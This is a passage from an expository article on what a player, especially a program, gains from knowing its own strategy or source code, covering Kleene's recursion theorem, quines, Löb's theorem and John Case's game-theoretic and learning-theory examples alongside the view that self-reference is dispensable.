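# What a player gains from knowing its own strategy or source code

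## What it means for a player to know its own strategy

A player in a game knows its own strategy, in the fullest sense, when it has access to a complete description of the rule it follows. People rarely have this. A chess player cannot write down the procedure she will use to choose her next forty moves. A computer program can have such access because all its moves come from a finite text, which a program can read. Computability theorists, game theorists, logicians and decision theorists have each asked whether this access lets a player achieve anything it otherwise could not. They have worked mostly separately and reached different answers. The mathematics goes back to 1938, when the American logician Stephen Kleene published a proof that a program for any computable task can obtain its own text.

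### Games, strategies and programs

A game consists of players, the moves each player can make in each situation, and a payoff for each way the game can end. A single agent facing a decision is a game with one player. A strategy is a rule that gives a player's move in every situation it can face, including situations that never come up. A program, or source code, is a finite text that specifies how to compute a strategy.

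Take a game with a pile of stones. Two players take turns, each removes one or two stones, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A good strategy is to leave the opponent a multiple of three whenever possible, and to take one stone when it is not possible. (From a multiple of three, the opponent's one can be met with two and the opponent's two with one, so the pile shrinks by threes down to nothing.) Here is a program for it in the language Python, where `n` is the size of the pile and `n % 3` is the remainder when 3 divides `n`:

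```
def move(n):
    r = n % 3
    return r if r > 0 else 1
```

And here is another:

```
def move(n):
    while n > 3:
        n = n - 3
    return n if n < 3 else 1
```

One program divides, and the other subtracts threes until it can't continue. They return the same move for every pile, so they compute the same strategy. An opponent could tell immediately which one is playing by reading the source code, but not by watching the moves. Infinitely many programs compute this strategy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* gives the standard way to produce more of them, which is to pad a program with steps that add some number and then subtract it. Each choice of number gives a different program with the same behaviour.

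Logicians call a program's behaviour its extension and its text its intension. The computer scientist G. A. Kavvos (2017) points out in *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* that there are levels between the two. Two programs may give the same outputs, give the same outputs using the same time and memory, or have identical text. The two stone-takers above give the same outputs, but the subtracting one slows down on large piles. Kavvos calls a program's access to its own code "intensional recursion", an apt name because the program has access to its text.

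"Knowing one's own strategy" can therefore mean knowing the behaviour or having the text. The text completely determines the behaviour, but a player who has the text may not know the behaviour. Even showing that the two programs above agree on every pile takes a small argument about remainders. For programs in general, no procedure can decide from the text alone whether a program computes a given strategy, by Rice's theorem, a standard result of computability theory.

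### Four grades of self-knowledge

A player may have a copy of its own text without having worked out what the text will make it do. It may also be able to run the text on a given situation to see which move it produces. It may be able to prove things about the text, for instance that the stone-taking program wins from a pile of ten if it moves first. Finally, it may know its next move before choosing it.

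Running a program shows what it does in one situation at a time, while a proof about it can cover infinitely many. *My Short Course on Machine Self-Reference*, a set of lecture slides by the computer scientist John Case, distinguishes a machine's complete text or wiring diagram, which he calls a low-level self-model, from general descriptions of how it tends to behave. Examples of such descriptions are that a machine computes a strictly increasing function, or that a person is grumpy 85% of the time on getting up. Case considers the low-level model more basic because a powerful and correct mathematical theory with access to the text may be able to prove the general facts from it, though this is not guaranteed.

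Foreknowledge of the next move differs from the other grades because it concerns the outcome of a computation the player is still running. A bystander with a copy of the program and a faster machine can run it on the present situation and learn the move early, but the player can't, because it is already running the program on that situation. The four grades are also not strictly ordered, since a player that acts from habit can know what it will do next without access to any description of how it works.

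### The infinite regress and the mirror

According to one tempting argument, even a bare copy of oneself is impossible. Case illustrates it with nested boxes. If a machine contains a complete model of itself, the model must show everything inside the machine, including the model. So the model contains another model, which contains another, and so on without end. The machine would have to be infinite, and therefore would not be a machine.

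Case accepts the argument that a machine cannot contain a complete model of itself, but he notes that it can still make one outside itself. He imagines a robot with a transparent front that stands before a mirror and a writing board. The robot sees its own mechanism in the mirror and copies it onto the board piece by piece, correcting for the reversal of left and right. It can then use the copy in any algorithmic way that somebody has built into the robot. On his web page *Machine Self-Reference*, Case concludes that complete low-level self-knowledge requires no regress, because the copy is external to the robot. He adds that programs, which may have no mirror, can get the same result by a mechanism logically similar to how single-celled organisms reproduce.

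The board arguably becomes part of the robot once the robot relies on it, and Case himself bolts the mirror and board to the robot's front when he turns the example into a model of human self-awareness. Even then, the regress does not return as long as the robot copies only its fixed mechanism. It would return if the picture also had to show the marks currently on the board, because the picture would then have to show itself. So a machine with Case's kind of self-knowledge has a complete account of its program, but not of everything currently in its memory.

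### The recursion theorem

For a program, the work of the mirror falls to a humble operation on texts. Take a program *q* that reads two inputs, and fix a value *a* for the first. It is easy to write a new program that reads only the second input and then behaves exactly as *q* would have behaved with *a* in first place: delete the instruction that reads the first input, and put in its stead a line that sets that variable to *a*. The substitution theorem (textbooks call it the s-m-n theorem) states that a program can do this rewriting. There is a program *S* which, given any *q* and any *a*, produces the text *S*(*q*, *a*), and for every input *x*

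*S*(*q*, *a*) run on *x* gives the same result as *q* run on (*a*, *x*).

Kleene's recursion theorem builds on this:

For every program *p* with two inputs, there is a program *e* such that, for every *x*, running *e* on *x* gives the same result as running *p* on (*e*, *x*).

Here *p* can be any computation on a program text and an input. By the theorem, there is a program *e* that performs this computation with its own text as the program text. "The same result" includes the case in which both run forever. The proof has three steps.

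1. Consider the following task on a text *t* and an input *x*: build the text *S*(*t*, *t*), and then run *p* on (*S*(*t*, *t*), *x*). Both parts are computable, so some program carries out the whole. Call it *d*.
2. Let *e* be the text *S*(*d*, *d*), that is, the program *d* with its own text written in as its first input.
3. Now run *e* on any *x*. Since *e* is *S*(*d*, *d*), the substitution theorem gives the same result as *d* run on (*d*, *x*). By the definition of *d*, that is the result of *p* run on (*S*(*d*, *d*), *x*). But *S*(*d*, *d*) is *e*, so the result is that of *p* run on (*e*, *x*), as the theorem claims.

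Kleene's second recursion theorem often feels like a trick. In *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, the logician Yiannis Moschovakis (2010) notes that Kleene stated and proved it in the last two lines of a section of a short paper, without drawing attention to it. When students asked Kleene how he had found the proof, he said he had just "fiddled around" with the substitution property. Moschovakis suspects that this answer was facetious and that similar results in the lambda calculus, another early model of computation, had guided him.

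This seems less paradoxical once we see that the text of *e* contains a quotation of the shorter text *d* and instructions for building *e* from *d*, not a copy of *e* itself. When the program runs, it follows these instructions and produces the whole of *e* in its working memory, which plays the part of Case's writing board. The computer scientist Stephen Fenner (2024) makes the same point in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation* about Turing machines, the simple tape-reading devices on which much of the theory is based. We can pretend that a machine starts with its own description on its tape, but it actually spends the first part of its run obtaining that description.

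A program needs very few capabilities to obtain a copy of itself. Neil Jones (2013), in *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability*, does the construction in a tiny language that can assign values to variables and take apart or join lists, but has no loops or tests. He also observes that Kleene's proof never uses an interpreter, a program that can run other programs, so having a copy of oneself requires less than being able to run it.

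Whether the theorem holds depends on the programming language. Fenner notes that it holds for every general-purpose language in ordinary use, such as C, Java or Python. Case mentions contrived systems that can express every computable function but for which the theorem fails. These systems must lack a computable substitution operation, since that is the only unusual requirement of the proof above.

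### A program that prints itself and a program that recognises itself

The simplest use of one's own text is to print it. A program that produces its own source code without being given it is a quine; Douglas Hofstadter coined the name in honour of the philosopher W. V. Quine. In the notation of the theorem, let *p* be the program that ignores *x* and outputs the text in its first input. Then *e*, whatever its input, outputs *e*. In Python one line is enough:

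```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

The part before the second semicolon stores a template under the name `s`. The template has a gap, marked `%r`, where Python can insert a string with its quotation marks. When Python fills the gap, it also turns the doubled percent sign into a single one. The last instruction fills the gap with the template itself and prints the result. Doing the substitution by hand gives back the original line, character for character. The template corresponds to *d* in the proof, and filling it with itself corresponds to forming *S*(*d*, *d*).

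Once a program can rebuild its own text it need not print it. The expression `s%s` stands for the complete text, and the programmer can put it wherever the text is wanted. Here it serves as one side of a comparison:

```
s='s=%r;print(int(input()==s%%s))';print(int(input()==s%s))
```

This program reads a line and outputs 1 if the line is identical to the program's own source code, and 0 otherwise. Case and Jones both give the general construction. They start with a program *p* that outputs 1 if its two inputs match and 0 otherwise, and the theorem turns *p* into a program *e* that outputs 1 when its input is *e* and 0 for any other input.

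The program recognises only its exact text. Adding a single space somewhere in the line makes the answer 0, although the altered program would compute exactly the same strategy. The difference between a copy of oneself and something that merely acts the same way will matter a good deal for players that read one another's source code before they move.

### What it costs to copy oneself and to run oneself

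Self-copying takes little extra computation. Case reports, from a 1994 monograph he wrote with James Royer, that in any natural programming system with efficient coding of programs, converting *p* to *e* takes time proportional to the length of *p*. The running time of *e* is then at most proportional to the sum of *p*'s length and running time. On each run, the player therefore needs time proportional to the size of its own text to make the copy, and after that it works about as fast as a program that was given the copy. Self-copying also makes the program longer. In the one-line examples, the instructions appear twice, once to be carried out and once inside quotation marks.

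A program that runs its own text can be much slower. Suppose a program computes the factorial of *n* (the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *n*) by getting its own text, running that text on *n* − 1, and multiplying the answer by *n*. The inner run also gets its text and runs it through an interpreter, which is itself running inside an interpreter, and so on through *n* levels. Jones reports that Amtoft and colleagues met this problem when they tried the construction in practice, and that the running time grew exponentially with *n*, although one would expect linear growth. This is consistent with Case's bound, which includes the running time of *p*, because here *p* itself calls the interpreter. Amtoft's group restored linear time by adding two features to the language: a constant whose value is always the text of the program now running, and a way to pass that text directly to the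 interpreter already running. However, every program in their language has the overhead of interpretation, and Jones finds the device somewhat inelegant.

A player that runs itself on a smaller problem will eventually finish, but one that runs itself on its present problem will not. One of Fenner's exercises describes a machine that, when its input is empty, runs its own text on the empty input and then does the opposite, rejecting if the run accepts and accepting if it rejects. This produces no contradiction because the machine never reaches an answer. Each run has to wait for another run inside it. The machine would run forever even if it didn't reverse the result. If a program halted after some number of steps, a complete run of the same program on the same input would take just as many steps, so a step-by-step simulation of it could not fit inside the original with time to spare. The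 ability to run its own text therefore does not by itself let a player foresee its next move. For that, the player needs some way to learn the result of a computation without going through all of it.

### Proving things about oneself

Proof is the obvious candidate, since a short proof can settle the outcome of a long computation. A proof system is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, which has axioms for the whole numbers with addition and multiplication. Checking a proof is mechanical, so a program can go through all possible texts in order and test whether each one proves a given sentence. Since one can code texts as numbers, "there is a proof of sentence *A*" is a statement about numbers. Peano arithmetic can therefore express claims about what is provable in it. It can also express claims about programs, including the one searching for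 proofs.

Self-reference shows that this ability has limits. Fenner describes a machine that gets its own text and searches for a proof that it will run forever on the empty input. If it finds such a proof, it halts. Suppose the proof system proves only truths. Then the machine can never find the proof, because it would halt and make the proven statement false. So the machine runs forever, and the system has no proof of this. Fenner uses the machine to give a short proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. Case's point that general facts about a machine may be provable from its text therefore has exceptions. An outsider who trusts the proof system can easily see that this machine runs forever, but the machine cannot reach that conclusion by searching through proofs.

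Gödel's own argument used a sentence to the effect of "I am not provable", which in Peano arithmetic turns out to be unprovable and, for that reason, true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Leon Henkin asked in 1952 about the reverse case: what of a sentence *B* that is equivalent, in Peano arithmetic, to the claim that *B* is provable? It is not obvious. If *B* has a proof, it is true, and if it has none, it is false, and neither possibility leads to a contradiction. Three years later Martin Löb settled the matter with a general theorem:

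If Peano arithmetic proves "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", then Peano arithmetic already proves *P*.

Henkin's sentence *B*, "I am provable", is equivalent to its own provability, so Peano arithmetic proves "if *B* is provable, then *B*". By Löb's theorem, it also proves *B*, and hence *B* is true.

The statement "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" seems a minimal requirement for a proof system, and it holds for every sentence *P* of Peano arithmetic. But by Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove the statement only for those sentences that it can already prove. A player that decides what to do by proving things about its own program will meet this limit wherever it needs a general assurance that what it proves is true. Löb's theorem is also closely related to the recursion theorem. Kavvos builds a small programming language with Löb's theorem as a typing rule, a rule about which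 kinds of data a program may take and return, and finds that one can interpret the rule as the type of Kleene's recursion theorem.

### Three views of what self-knowledge is worth

Case holds that self-knowledge is valuable to a player because it is sometimes an important part of a winning strategy and allows short programs and short proofs. A second view is that a player doesn't need it, because whatever a self-referential program or sentence achieves can also be achieved without self-reference. Case agrees that everything computable can be computed without self-reference, so he differs from the second view mainly on whether brevity and winning particular games are gains of another kind. A third view, from the study of decisions, is that an agent cannot know what it will choose while it is still deciding. This view concerns foreknowledge of the next move, not whether a player can have a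 copy of its own strategy or code, so it is compatible with either of the others. The three views disagree on narrower questions: whether self-reference shortens proofs, whether it explains how programs that read each other's code come to cooperate, whether knowing its strategy can compensate a player for forgetting its earlier moves, whether an agent can trust its own reasoning, and whether it can predict itself without contradiction.

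## The view that self-knowledge wins games and shortens programs

A general theorem about what self-reference contributes to a programming language would strongly support the view that self-knowledge wins games and shortens programs. Case, in *Directions for Computability Theory Beyond Pure Mathematical*, reports that he has looked for one but has not found it. The closest result is a theorem by his student James Royer, which shows that some programming systems have self-reference but lack if-then-else, others have if-then-else but lack self-reference, and any system with both has every control structure. Case's argument therefore rests mainly on examples of short programs and winning strategies.

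Several of the examples are theorems that Case reads as games with two moves. In a theorem of the form "for every A there is a B that beats it", player 1 names an A and hopes that nothing beats it. Player 2 sees the A and replies with a B. The theorem is true exactly when player 2 always has a winning reply.

### A short program for a huge set

In one of these games, player 1 names a computable function *H*, which may grow as fast as player 1 likes. Player 2 must then name a program *e* that decides a finite set of whole numbers, meaning it halts on every input and outputs 1 if the number is in the set and 0 if not. Player 2 wins if the set has more than *H*(*s*) members, where *s* is the size of *e* in bits.

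Suppose player 1 names *H*(*n*) = 2^*n*. A program of 1,000 bits then has to accept more than 2^1000 numbers, and 2^1000 itself has 302 digits. The program is far too small to contain a list of them. The obvious plan is to accept everything up to some cut-off, but the cut-off has to suit the length of the program, and the length depends on what player 2 writes into the program, including the cut-off. A self-copy removes the circularity. On input *x*, the program *e*

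1. builds a copy of its own text;
2. measures the copy, which gives *s*;
3. computes *H*(*s*);
4. outputs 1 if *x* ≤ *H*(*s*), and 0 otherwise.

It accepts the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on up to *H*(*s*), which makes *H*(*s*) + 1 numbers in all. With 1,000 bits it accepts 2^1000 + 1 numbers and wins by one. In Python, a small change to the quine given earlier produces a complete winning move against this *H*:

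```
s='s=%r;print(int(int(input())<=2**(8*len(s%%s))))';print(int(int(input())<=2**(8*len(s%s))))
```

As before, `s%s` stands for the full text of the program. `len` counts its 93 characters, which make 744 bits at eight bits each. The program therefore prints 1 for every whole number from 0 to 2^744, and 0 for anything larger.

Case argues that *e* cannot be working from a table, because no table of the set would fit inside it. He does not compare *e* with the shortest program that decides the same set without a self-copy, and player 2 can win this game without self-reference by choosing a large enough cut-off in advance. The self-knowledge belongs to the submitted program, which has access to its own text. Player 2 needs only a method for turning any *H* into a suitable *e*, and the recursion theorem supplies a computable one.

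### When neither player can compute the bound

The winning program above has to compute *H*, but in Case's stronger theorem player 1 can name any limit-computable function. A function *H* is limit-computable if there is a program *G* that, given a number *n* and a stage *t*, outputs a guess *G*(*n*, *t*) at *H*(*n*), and for each *n* the guesses are all correct from some stage onwards. The guesses don't show when this stage has been reached.

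Such functions can outgrow every computable function. For example, if all programs are numbered, *H*(*n*) can be defined as one more than the largest output that any of programs 0 to *n* gives on input *n*, ignoring those that never halt on it. No program computes *H*. But a program can guess *H*(*n*) by running each of programs 0 to *n* on input *n* for *t* steps and adding one to the largest output so far. As *t* grows, the guess can rise when another program halts, and it stops changing once every program that will ever halt has done so. If player 1 names *H*, the old *e* is useless, because no program can carry out its third step.

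Case's new program does not wait for the final value. On input *x*, it works out how many of the numbers below *x* it accepts, and it accepts *x* if that count is no greater than *G*(*s*, *x*), the current guess at *H*(*s*). Suppose the guesses run 2, 0, 0, 3 and then stay at 3:

| Input *x* | Numbers accepted below *x* | Current guess at *H*(*s*) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
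| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The program accepts 0, 3, 4 and 5 and rejects everything from 6 on. That makes four accepted numbers, one more than *H*(*s*). The same thing happens for any *H*. Once the guesses have settled, the program keeps accepting numbers until its count passes *H*(*s*), then rejects all the rest. If the early guesses were much too high, the count may already have passed *H*(*s*), and the program accepts nothing more. Either way, the set is finite and large enough. The program gives a definite answer for every number, but its answers never show that it has accepted its last one.

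### Royer and Case on program length

Both theorems are also about succinctness if we think of tables as a very weak programming language, in which a program for a finite set has to list its members. Under both theorems, a program in a full language can be shorter than any equivalent table by a margin that no limit-computable function bounds.

Royer and Case prove results of this kind for languages between these extremes in their monograph *Subrecursive Programming Systems* (1994). A subrecursive programming system is, roughly, a language in which an algorithm can always determine the result of running a given program on a given input. Examples include a language whose only loops are bounded, and Turing machines with a built-in clock that stops each machine after a number of steps given by some polynomial in the input's length. Royer and Case construct progressions of such systems, each more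 succinct than the one before. For any limit-computable *H*, the richer system has some program of size *s* whose shortest equivalent in the poorer system is larger than *H*(*s*). The programs that show this decide only finite sets, so the saving does not come from computing anything complicated.

In *Succinctness for Singleton Sets*, Royer and Case (1994) raise an objection to their own result. The finite sets are immense, with no limit-computable bound on their size, so one can reasonably deny that deciding them is simple. They therefore examine how much shorter programs can be when each set has only one member.

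Szabo (1996), in *Book Review*, describes another of their findings, that programs whose running time grows with the square of the input's length can be shorter than those whose running time grows in proportion to it. For some functions, the shorter program also runs in time proportional to the input's length, but it is impossible to prove that it does. Szabo adds that most of the results hold for almost any measure of program size.

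The recursion theorem is one of the main tools in these proofs. However, the results compare richer languages with poorer ones. They show that self-referential programs can be extremely short, but not that a program in the same language would have to be longer without self-reference.

### Doing the opposite of a prediction

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no machine can tell, for every machine, whether it will ever halt. Case turns this into a game too. Player 1 names a machine *C* that is supposed to answer YES or NO when asked whether any given machine will halt. Player 2 replies with a machine that copies itself, shows the copy to *C* and waits. If *C* answers YES, Player 2's machine loops forever, and if *C* answers NO, it halts. *C* is wrong in both cases, and it also fails if it never answers.

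Fenner's machine was meant to run its own text and reverse the result, but it never got a result because each run had to wait for another run of the same program to finish. Player 2's machine waits for *C* instead, and *C* loses if it doesn't answer in finite time.

A self-copy lets player 2 win only if it also knows *C* and moves second. If player 2 had to name its machine first, player 1 could choose between a device that answers YES to everything and one that answers NO to everything, and one of these would be right about that machine. The game with the finite set reverses in the same way, because for any fixed set there is an *H* that exceeds its size.

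### A learner that never settles

Case's other examples come from the theory of inductive inference, which studies how algorithms find rules from data. A learner is a program that receives the values *f*(0), *f*(1), *f*(2), … of an unknown computable function *f* one at a time. After each value, it outputs a program as its guess. The learner succeeds on *f* if from some point on it always outputs the same program and that program computes *f*. It does not have to detect that it has reached this point. In 1975, Lenore and Manuel Blum compared this task to a physicist's search for a law to explain a growing body of experimental results.

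We can code programs as numbers, so a function's values can include programs. A function *f* is self-describing if its first value, *f*(0), is a program for *f*. Changing the value at 0 is enough to make any computable function *g* self-describing, because by the recursion theorem there is a program *e* that outputs its own text on input 0 and *g*(*x*) on every other input *x*.

These functions are very easy to learn because the learner outputs the first value as its guess and never changes it. Functions that are zero from some point on are also easy. *Limits of Computational Learning* (Kötzing, 2012) shows that the learner can guess that the values so far will continue with zeros for ever. It leaves final zeros out of its list so that the text of the guess stays the same while more zeros arrive. After the values 5, 3, 0, 0, for example, it guesses "5, 3, then zeros".

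But no single learner can handle both classes, as Jānis Bārzdiņš and the Blums proved in the 1970s. In the corresponding game, player 1 names a learner *M*, and player 2 has to find a function in one of the two classes on which *M* fails. We can assume that *M* outputs a guess after every finite list of values, because any list might continue with zeros for ever, and *M* would fail on that function if it got stuck. Player 2 writes a program *e* that has *M* built in and produces its values in order:

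1. The value at 0 is *e*, the program's own text.
2. Given the values so far, *e* searches through all finite continuations for one that would make *M* change its present guess.
3. When it finds such a continuation, it adopts it as its next values and goes back to step 2.

If every search succeeds, *e* computes a function that is defined on every input and is self-describing because its first value is *e*. *M* changes its guess infinitely often on this function, so it fails. If some search never ends, *M* will keep its present guess whatever comes next. Two functions that extend the list so far are the one that continues with zeros forever and the one that continues with a single 1 and then zeros forever. Both are zero from some point on, and *M* makes the same final guess for both, so it is wrong about at least one of them.

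A plausible compromise is a learner that takes the first value as its guess until it has seen ten zeros in a row, then switches to "zeros from here on", and returns to the first value if a nonzero value appears. Against this learner, *e* outputs its own text, then ten zeros, then a 1, then ten more zeros, then another 1, and so on forever. The learner's first guess was right, but it abandons that guess infinitely many times.

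Different programs can compute the same function, so a learner could keep changing its program and still be correct. Kötzing states a stronger theorem that covers this case. Even a learner that may change its program forever, as long as all its guesses are correct from some point on, cannot handle both classes. His proof for the class of all computable functions can be adapted to show this. This time *e* searches for a continuation after which *M*'s guess outputs a value for some later input, and then outputs a different value on that input. If the searches always succeed, *M* makes infinitely many wrong guesses about a self-describing function. If one search never succeeds, then *M*, given zeros from there on, guesses only programs that output nothing on inputs beyond the data it has seen, so all these guesses are wrong.

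Case takes the non-union theorem to suggest that science needs researchers with different and incompatible styles of thinking. He also uses a self-knowing program to argue against the sensible-sounding rule that a learner should never guess a program whose output contradicts the data already seen. Some functions take only finitely many different values, the largest of which is a program for the function itself. A learner can learn all of these functions by always guessing the largest value seen so far. Rolf Wiehagen found that no learner obeying the rule can learn them all.

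In Case's proof, *e* outputs its own text first and only zeros and ones after that. Before each zero or one, it works out what the learner would guess after seeing a 0 and after seeing a 1. If the guess would be the same either way, *e* outputs 0, which Case calls the "passive ploy". Otherwise it uses the "aggressive ploy" and outputs a value that makes the learner change its guess. A successful learner changes its guess only finitely often, so *e* eventually uses only the passive ploy. By then the learner's guess is correct, so the guessed program outputs 0 for the next input. But the learner would have made the same guess if the next value had been 1, and that guess would have contradicted the data. The rule applies to that alternative data too, because another use of the recursion theorem shows that every finite list of values begins some function in the class.

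### Infinitely many programs that know one another

Case's 1994 paper *Infinitary Self-Reference in Learning Theory* takes its title from an extension of Kleene's theorem that he proved in 1974. The extension provides infinitely many programs, each of which can use copies of itself and all the others. Case (2011), in *Algorithmic Scientific Inference Within Our Computable Expected Reality*, illustrates its use with the functions for which all but finitely many values are programs for the function itself. A learner that repeats the latest value is eventually always right, although its guess may be a different program each time. Can another learner settle on a single program for each of these functions?

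Kötzing uses Case's extension to prove that no learner can. At each stage, player 2 has a list of values and two new programs, *a* and *b*. Each program is ready to output the list followed by its own text over and over. If neither program's repetitions ever changed the learner's guess, the learner would end with the same guess for two different functions in the class and be wrong about one of them. So enough repetitions of one program, say *a*, must change the guess. Player 2 adds those repetitions to the list and starts the next stage with two more programs. But *a* is now one of the function's values, so it has to compute the whole function, including all the later stages. It therefore needs access to the programs in those stages, and they need access to *a*. Case and Harrington proved that no learner can settle on a single program here even if that program is allowed finitely many mistakes.

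### Artificial examples and human self-reflection

One natural objection is that nobody is likely to meet, outside a proof, a function whose values are programs for that same function. Case mentions work on whether the learning theorems survive when the self-referential tricks are destroyed, but he himself replies that a self-reference proof is such a simple reason for a result that there is probably room for other reasons, some of which may involve natural examples. He points out that Gödel's unprovable sentence was also contrived, and that logicians later found quite natural statements that are unprovable. That single precedent is a reasonable ground for hope, but it does not guarantee that the same will happen in learning theory. Case also remarks that self-reference proofs of such theorems are generally more succinct than the alternatives, though he is judging from experience and this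 is not a theorem about the length of formal proofs.

Case is more speculative about people, suggesting that human self-reflection may have evolved because compact brains were an advantage and because our ancestors had to win "survival games". His monograph with Royer contains a related idea, which Szabo quotes. In a 1982 discussion with a group of mathematical biologists, someone suggested that the genetic programs guiding embryonic development are probabilistic. Case thought this could happen naturally if probabilistic programs were shorter than ordinary ones, since a random genetic search might find short working programs before long ones. None of the theorems bears on this directly. They concern programs with a complete copy of their own text, whereas human self-reflection, as Case notes, gives us no view of our own neurons or synaptic chemistry.

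## The view that self-knowledge can be dispensed with

In most games the moves alone determine the payoffs, so two programs that make the same moves in every situation earn the same amount, even if their source code differs. Consulting its own code gives a program no advantage in such a game, because a program that doesn't consult its code can play the same strategy.

The recursion theorem gives a program *e* that performs some task *p* on its own text. Writing the text of *e* into *p* as a fixed first input produces a new program, *S*(*p*, *e*). By the substitution theorem, *S*(*p*, *e*) gives the same result on every *x* as *p* run on (*e*, *x*), which is also what *e* gives on *x*. The new program therefore behaves like *e*, but it never copies itself. It works from the stored text of *e*, which is not its own text because *S*(*p*, *e*) contains all of *e* and more.

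The twin still has a complete description of its strategy, since *e* computes that strategy. In a game with finitely many situations, a player doesn't need even this description, because a table that lists one move for each situation plays just as well. Case does not dispute this part of the deflationary view.

### Winning strategies that no program can carry out

In some games one player has a winning strategy that no program can play. Giving a program a copy of its own source code doesn't help in these games, because the result is still a program.

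Michael Rabin gave the first example in 1957. *Computational Playability of Backward-Induction Solutions and Nash Equilibria* (Tashiro, 1997) describes it as a three-move game. Both players know a computable function *h*. Player 1 names a number *x*, player 2 replies with *y*, and player 1 finishes with *z*. Player 1 wins if *h*(*z*) = *x* + *y*, so player 2 has to make *x* + *y* a number that *h* never outputs. Rabin chooses an *h* that misses infinitely many numbers, but no program can list infinitely many of the missed numbers.

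Data compression provides a function of this kind. Call a number compressible if it can be printed by a program less than half as long as its binary form. Let *z* encode a program and a number of steps. If the program prints a number within those steps and is short enough to show that the number is compressible, *h*(*z*) is that number. Otherwise, *h*(*z*) is a fixed compressible number. Player 1 wins by producing a short program that prints *x* + *y*, and player 2 wins by making *x* + *y* incompressible.

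Player 2 always has a winning reply, because there are too few short programs to print all the long numbers. But no program can always find one. If a program *e* chooses the replies, player 1 can open with *x* = 2^*k* for a large enough *k*. The text of *e* and the few digits needed to write *k* are enough to compute *x* + *y*, which has more than *k* binary digits. The resulting program is less than half as long as that number, so player 1 wins. The argument applies to every *e*, including one that starts by copying its own source code.

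Tashiro's own game has two moves, and each player tries to keep its score low. Every program and every finite computation has a number. Player 1 names *x*, and player 2 sees it and names *y*. Player 2 scores *x* if *y* encodes a complete run of program *x* on input *x*, and *x* + *y* + 1 otherwise. Player 1's score follows the same rule with *x* and *y* exchanged. Backward induction, the standard method of solving a game from its last move to its first, requires player 2 to make its best reply, which is the number of the run if program *x* halts on *x*, and 0 if it doesn't. A program that always found this reply would solve the halting problem, so no such program exists, although a simple program can compute every payoff.

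The loss is small, however, since a player 2 who always names 0 scores at most one point more than perfect play would. Tashiro also shows that a program can decide whether any pair of moves is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing only its own move. Checking one pair is much easier than finding the best reply to every *x*.

*Complexity of winning strategies* (Blass, 1972) describes far worse cases. It studies games with no limit on the number of moves, in which every play reaches a point where a program can tell who has won. One of the players always has a winning strategy in such a game. In Blass's example, the first player names a number *n*, and the second says whether *n* belongs to a certain set *A*. Both then list numbers under rules that a player on the wrong side of the question cannot obey forever, and the first to break them loses. Any winning strategy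 for the second player therefore has to answer every question about *A* correctly. Blass can make *A* so complicated that the second player would still fail with a device that solves the halting problem, or with a second device that solves it for programs using the first, and so on through any finite number of devices. A copy of the player's own source code would not help, since it is a finite string that any program could store.

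### The huge finite set without a self-copy

Case's game with finite sets is a more serious test, because the payoff depends on the program's size as well as its behaviour. To beat player 1's *H*, a program of *s* bits must accept more than *H*(*s*) numbers, but only finitely many. Case's program does this by measuring the size of a copy of itself. The calculation below is not Case's, but it is short enough to check by hand.

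Let *M*(*n*) be the largest of the values *H*(0), *H*(1), …, *H*(*n*). Player 2 picks a number *n* and writes a program that accepts *x* whenever *x* ≤ *M*(*n*). The program accepts *M*(*n*) + 1 numbers. If its size *s* is no more than *n*, then *H*(*s*) is no more than *M*(*n*), and player 2 wins. (*M* replaces *H* because *H* might go up and down, and *H*(*n*) could be smaller than *H*(*s*).)

Player 2 still needs an *n* at least as large as the length in bits of the program that contains it. Such an *n* exists because the rest of the program has a fixed length and the number of digits in *n* grows only like log *n*. Suppose the instructions for computing *H* and taking the maximum fill 1,000 characters. With *n* = 10,000, the program has 1,005 characters, or 8,040 bits at eight bits each, which is less than *n*. Player 2 can find a suitable *n* for any *H* by trying 1, 2, 3 and so on,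 so this method is just as mechanical as the recursion theorem.

When *H*(*n*) = 2^*n*, one short line of Python is enough:

```
print(int(int(input())<=2**256))
```

The line has 32 characters, or 256 bits. It accepts every number from 0 to 2^256, so it wins by one, as the self-copying program did with 93 characters. Changing 256 to 999 keeps the line the same length and lets it win by an enormous margin.

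The same idea works in Case's harder game, where *H* is only limit-computable and player 2 has a program *G* that guesses its values. For a fixed *n*, the largest of the current guesses at *H*(0), …, *H*(*n*) eventually settles on *M*(*n*). Player 2's program can therefore accept *x* whenever the count of accepted numbers below *x* is at most this largest guess. It ends up accepting more than *M*(*n*) numbers, again without needing a copy of itself.

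A defender of Case could reply that *n* is an upper bound on the program's size, so the programmer has built a fact about the program into it. This is true, but it is very modest self-knowledge. A program can easily state a bound on its own length, because a large number takes few digits to write. It cannot fit a word-for-word quotation of itself inside itself, so full self-copying needs the recursion theorem.

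### When the payoff depends on the text

Wiring in a constant fails when a program's exact text matters. Jones describes a program that outputs 1 on its own text and 0 on everything else. Suppose a player scores a point for submitting such a program, and let *e* be one that scores. A different program that stores *e* as a constant can behave identically, outputting 1 on *e* and 0 on everything else, but it scores nothing because it outputs 1 on the text of *e* instead of its own.

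A player also cannot win this game without a description of itself. One can run any winning program on all possible texts in order until it outputs 1, and the text that produced the 1 is the program's own. A winner therefore contains enough information to reconstruct itself, whether or not its author used the recursion theorem to write it.

Case's self-describing functions, whose first value is a program for the function itself, are less demanding. If *e* computes such a function, so does its twin, because *e* is still a correct program for the twin's function. The player needs some complete description of its strategy, since it has to output one, but that description doesn't have to be its own text.

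So the disagreement depends on whether a player's text affects the payoff or only its behaviour does. A player never needs access to its own text if only behaviour matters, but it may need it if the text matters too. In the finite-set game, the only feature of the text that affects the payoff is its length, which player 2 can bound in advance, while in the recognition game every character matters. Program games, in which players read one another's source code before moving, can depend on the text in either way.

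### Programming languages without self-reference

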